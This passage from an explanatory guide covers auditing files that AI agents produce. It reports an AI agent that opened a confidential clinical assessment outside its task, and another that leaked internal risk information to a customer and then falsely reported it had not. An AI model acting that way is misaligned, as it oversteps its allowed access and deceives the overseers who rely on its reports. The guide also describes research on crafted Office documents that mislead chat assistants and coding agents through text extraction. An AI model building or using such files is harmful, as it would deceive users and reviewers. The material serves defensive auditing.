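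Li used these differences to build five misleading documents, none of which contained instructions to the model. The documents misled all four chat assistants tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and all four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Antigravity and GitHub Copilot CLI). Each system got at least one document wrong in all ten attempts. The failure rate over 400 trials was 64%, and Gemini failed all of its trials.

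Claude Code and Antigravity did best, failing in 24% and 22% of trials, because they unpacked the archive and inspected its parts. Claude's chat assistant failed in 80%. In a separate test, Li gave three current models the same extracted text, and all three gave the wrong answer every time. Claude Opus 5.5 checked an inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those too, so the total appeared correct.

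### What this means for reviewing outgoing files

Both studies tested files that people give to models. Neither tested a reviewer of outgoing files, but an AI or text-based reviewer probably misses the same content, because it relies on the same kinds of extractor.

If the extractor drops a footer, the reviewer will miss a confidential client name in it that every recipient can read. A search for a figure as it appears on the page may fail because the extractor outputs the stored number. When the extractor does expose hidden text, the reviewer may catch the leak, but the text usually isn't labeled as hidden. A manager who can't find that text on the page may conclude that the AI made it up.

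An image of the page can correct a misleading text extraction. When Li tested the document application Notion with four models, only Grok 4.6, which also viewed an image of the page, resisted all five documents. But a reviewer who sees only images of the visible sheets will miss a hidden one. In the fourth step, the reviewer therefore needs to compare the text in the file with the view on the screen.

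### Prism

Li's proposed defense, Prism, works out what a person would see by applying the display rules in the OOXML specification. The rules determine whether text is hidden, how a number appears and whether a footer belongs to the page. They don't fully determine the layout, so for text boxes and slides Prism can display the document in two different programs and have a vision model read the results. If the results differ, Prism marks that part as ambiguous.

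Applying the rules takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for an ordinary conversion with markitdown. Displaying the document takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations need this slower step.

Prism recovered the correct view of all five misleading documents and of 28 further variants. When three models answered questions about the variants, all 84 answers based on ordinary extracted text were wrong, and none of the 84 based on Prism's text were wrong. Li generated the variants from mechanisms that Prism already handled, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would handle documents built in entirely different ways. The fast step doesn't yet cover text in Excel charts or the content of PowerPoint slides.

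Li built Prism to protect a model from misleading files. Its main mode would be a poor choice for finding leaks because it passes only the visible text to the model, so an AI reviewer would never receive the contents of a hidden sheet. Its checking mode is more suitable because it compares an extractor's output with the visible text and reports hidden text, missing text and changed values. But it can report hidden text only if the extractor outputs it, so it could miss the data behind a pivot table, which the list of parts would reveal.

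### False alarms

Many features an audit looks for are common in ordinary files. Liu and colleagues wrote a detection rule for each of their 21 constructions and ran the rules on 4,263 public files. At least one rule matched in 748 files, or 17.5%. That total depends on the mix of formats, but it gives an idea of the workload. If a company sent out 1,000 such files a week and a reviewer spent five minutes on each matched file, the reviews would take almost 15 hours a week.

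Some rules were noisier than others. Six constructions appeared in none of the files and ten in fewer than 2% of files of their format, so a match for any of these 16 is worth investigating. The other five appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% and include hidden columns, picture descriptions and hyperlinks whose visible words differ from the address. Li similarly found number formats that substantially change the displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets, and footers in 56% of Word documents.

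A feature such as a hidden sheet is weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a file. It is also weak evidence of a leak, because the sheet may contain salaries or just a list of countries. An alert that shows the reviewer the sheet's first few rows is much more useful than one that reads only "hidden sheet found". A company that always starts from the same template can also record what the template contains and report only additions.

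Prism's checking mode compares content instead of just looking for features, and it flagged only five of 193 harmless documents, or 2.6%. Those documents came from a software library's test collection, so the rate for a company's own files could be quite different. Li counted all five as false alarms because nobody had planted anything in them, but several did contain hidden material, such as text outside the visible slide, that a company would want to know about before sending the file to a client.

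### Comparing the file with the task

The sixth step should include anything the user asked the agent to remove. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied a mistake that a search for leftover content can miss, in which the model removes an item as asked but then mentions the removal in the finished work. In one real conversation, a user asked the model to remove a password from code they planned to share. The model deleted the password, then repeated it in a comment explaining the change.

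The researchers tested six models on 100 tasks, both in a chat and as agents working with files. After the user withdrew an item, about half of the replies mentioned the edit. A reader who saw only the reply could identify the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases.

Most of these mentions were in remarks before or after the requested text. The rate within the text was 4.6% in chats and 13.8% for agents, and a human check reduced these to 3.6% and 7.6%. The rates within the text are a better guide to Office files, which don't normally include the agent's chat remarks. But the study didn't test Office files, and an agent could also mention an edit in speaker notes, a comment or a log sheet.

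An auditor who knows what the user withdrew can search every part of the file for it, along with phrases such as "removed" and "as requested". A filter Zhang and colleagues based on this principle cut the share of replies that revealed the item to 1.3% in chats and 3.1% for agents. The filter had the withdrawn items and their other names in a list that a company would have to compile from the conversation.

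The finished file also can't show everything the agent read. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, that had to review a clinical trial's compliance status. The task covered only the trial's status record, but the agent also opened an assessment marked confidential. Its main answer didn't mention what it had learned, but when the researchers asked a follow-up question, it confirmed that a participant had wanted to leave the trial. An audit of the first answer would have found no leak, although the agent could have included the information in its next report.

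To detect this, an auditor needs a list of permitted sources, written before the work starts, and a record of what the agent opened. The agent's own account isn't a substitute. Baek and colleagues observed an agent that gave a customer internal risk information meant only for a supervisor, then falsely reported that it hadn't.

### Records of the agent's work

Some Excel agents keep a log in the workbook itself. Claude for Excel does this if the user turns logging on. DataSnipper's agents create a log sheet by default, according to the company's *Excel Agents audit activity log*. Any user can turn logging off for themselves, in which case the agents record nothing, and an administrator can control it for the whole organization. The auditor should read the log and then remove it from the client's copy, because the record of an edit may contain the data the user wanted to keep out.

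A log outside the workbook is harder for the user to change and doesn't travel with the file, but a company's access to one depends on its subscription. In a June 2026 help page, Anthropic stated that observability and auditability were not available for Claude for Excel on the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans. A small consultancy on the Team plan therefore has to rely on the log sheet and the chat history, which is in the user's browser and can be deleted by the user.

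Enterprise customers can get records in two ways. They can send the add-in's telemetry (its activity records) to their own monitoring system, as can companies that run the add-in through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Their software can also now retrieve records of Claude for Excel sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API. Anthropic's *Work across apps* extends this to the Word, PowerPoint and Outlook add-ins. The ordinary Enterprise audit logs still don't cover the add-ins.

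The telemetry records the user's request, the address of the open document, and the input and output of each tool Claude used. An older guide, Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents*, also lists the number of cells Claude read and wrote among the recorded data. In the sixth step of an audit, these records can show that a figure on a slide came from a confidential workbook.

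By default, the add-in cuts off each recorded input or output after 4,000 characters, roughly two pages of text. If Claude read a 50-page board paper, the record may show that it opened the paper but not the passage it used. An administrator can raise the limit to 32,000 characters in some setups. The telemetry also normally omits Claude's replies, its clarifying questions and the user's answers to them.

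According to Anthropic's current documentation, the approval field records only whether the add-in required approval when the tool started. It doesn't show whether an approval prompt appeared or how the user answered. Other fields usually record a refusal, but not always. In the older guide, the value "manual" meant that the user had approved the action. A company that counted "manual" entries as approvals could overstate how many edits its employees had approved.

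Telemetry also creates another copy of the confidential data. It can include the contents of documents, emails and calendars, and Anthropic tells customers to restrict access to the system that receives it. If many more people have access to the monitoring system than to the board papers, the audit trail itself exposes confidential data.

Auditing files that agents write outside Office requires separate records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes session records that include prompts, replies and the content of tool calls. They don't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Copilot's records are in Microsoft's Purview. A company that uses several of these products may have to search a different system for each file, so it helps to note which agent made a file, and when, before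 anyone strips the metadata.
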